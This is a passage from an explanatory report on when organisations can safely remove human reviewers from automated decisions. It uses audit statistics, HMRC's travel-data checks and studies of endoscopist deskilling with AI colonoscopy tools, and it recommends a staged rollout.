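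Regular audits can detect drift, but they are slow to detect small changes. If an organisation audits 250 random cases a month and the error rate rises to 1 percent, a month's sample has a 92 percent chance of containing at least one error. If the rate rises to only 0.2 percent, the chance is 39 percent. The organisation should therefore also monitor daily figures, such as the number of flags and the mix of cases.

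### When to bring people back

An organisation should decide before it removes reviewers what would make it bring them back. Three triggers cover most of the danger.

- **A rising error bound.** People return when the upper limit from recent audits exceeds the highest error rate the organisation accepts. The estimate itself is a worse trigger, because it can be zero simply because the sample was small. The upper limit also rises when the organisation cuts back its audits, so saving money on them can't make the system look safer.

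- **A new population.** A new region, language or type of claim can have a very different error rate from the cases in the last audit. People should review a sample of the new cases before the system acts on them alone.

- **A new action attached to an old score.** If a score that used to trigger a letter now triggers a suspension, as in the earlier example of an agency with a backlog, the old audit still describes the error rate but not the harm.

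Someone has to be responsible for acting on the triggers. HMRC had no single senior person in charge of the travel-data checks, and operational staff decided to drop the payroll check without formally assessing the risks. A cross-government board had approved the wider rollout based on the pilot, but HMRC didn't have to tell the board when it changed the process.

The agency can bring people back without having them review every case. If the problem is confined to one region, people can review that region's cases while the system handles the rest. The agency can also return to a milder action, such as a letter, while it looks for the cause.

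### Whether people can still do the work

A plan to restore human review depends on having people who know how to do it. HMRC had intended to use experienced compliance staff for its rollout. When they weren't available, it used temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved the check to the end of the process. In an answer published by UK Parliament (2025), the government said HMRC had left the check out of around 23,500 enquiries "in order to streamline the process".

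Even experienced staff may get worse at a task if they rely on AI for it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The tool was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

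The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study can't show that the AI caused the fall. The patients were different, although the result held after statistical adjustment for age and sex. The number of examinations also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result. After the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations in which they used it, a lower rate than they had achieved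 without it before. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without the tool.

Later research hasn't confirmed a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

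| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. One explanation is that any loss of skill is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. But the trial was too small to rule out a real decline. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and the practice they gained during the trial could have hidden a loss.

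*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single Japanese centre, though ordinary learning could have hidden a decline there too. A much larger US study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), found that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at clinics that received AI tools, but it did not settle whether endoscopists lost skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one clinical study, the Polish one.

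The Polish result alone is therefore not a good reason for a hospital to reject a useful tool. But all of these doctors continued to perform colonoscopies, with or without AI. An organisation that removes its reviewers gives them no practice, and many will leave. The colonoscopy studies did not measure how well someone reviews claims after two years in another job.

Ghanem proposes scheduling regular unaided work and measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch on their own. Audits can provide some of this practice, because auditors judge cases without seeing the system's answer. The 3,000 audits in the example would occupy about 1.4 people for a year, whereas reviewing every flag would take 11. If the agency suddenly had to restore full review, it would be nearly ten people short. It has to plan where they would come from, how long their training would take, and what happens to flagged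 claims in the meantime. For a benefits agency, it is usually safest to keep paying those claims.

### Removing people in stages

An organisation can find many of these problems before they do much harm by removing reviewers gradually.

1. **Run the system silently.** People decide every case as before, while the system records what it would have done without showing them. A specialist who doesn't know which answer came from the system settles the disagreements. The specialist also examines a random sample of the cases in which both agreed, since both may be wrong. This stage saves no staff time, and the organisation pays for the system as well.

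2. **Let it act on a reversible subset.** The system handles one type of case in which the organisation can quickly undo a mistake, under a daily cap and with automatic halts. Staff phone some of the people affected to find out whether they understood the notice and how long a correction took.

3. **Audit before expanding.** The organisation waits until it knows the outcome of nearly all the cases in the subset, then audits a random sample, including cases the system passed over. It expands only if the upper limit on the error rate is acceptable for the next group and the action planned for it.

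4. **Change one thing at a time.** A larger number of cases, a new population and a harsher action each need their own test. If the organisation changes all of them together and errors rise, it won't know which change to reverse.

The silent stage has to supply most of the evidence about accuracy, because the capped stage, at 50 cases a week, would take 60 weeks to collect 3,000 cases. The capped stage tests whether people understand a letter, whether the phone lines can handle the calls, and whether a stopped payment resumes, none of which the silent stage can test.

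HMRC's second rollout resembles the capped stage. HMRC limited the number of new cases, restored the payroll check at the start, removed Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and added data on sea and rail crossings. It also carried out internal quality checks and follow-up calls. This caution delays the savings the checks were supposed to bring. HMRC had assumed savings of £128m in 2025–26 but estimated those from the first rollout at £60m, less than assumed mainly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned. It expects the longer-term total to be much the same.

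Even after the last expansion, the organisation can leave a small random share of cases entirely to people. If staff decide 2 percent of cases without seeing the system's output, the organisation can keep comparing their decisions with the system's, and a few staff will still do the work every day. The organisation gives up 2 percent of the savings by doing this.
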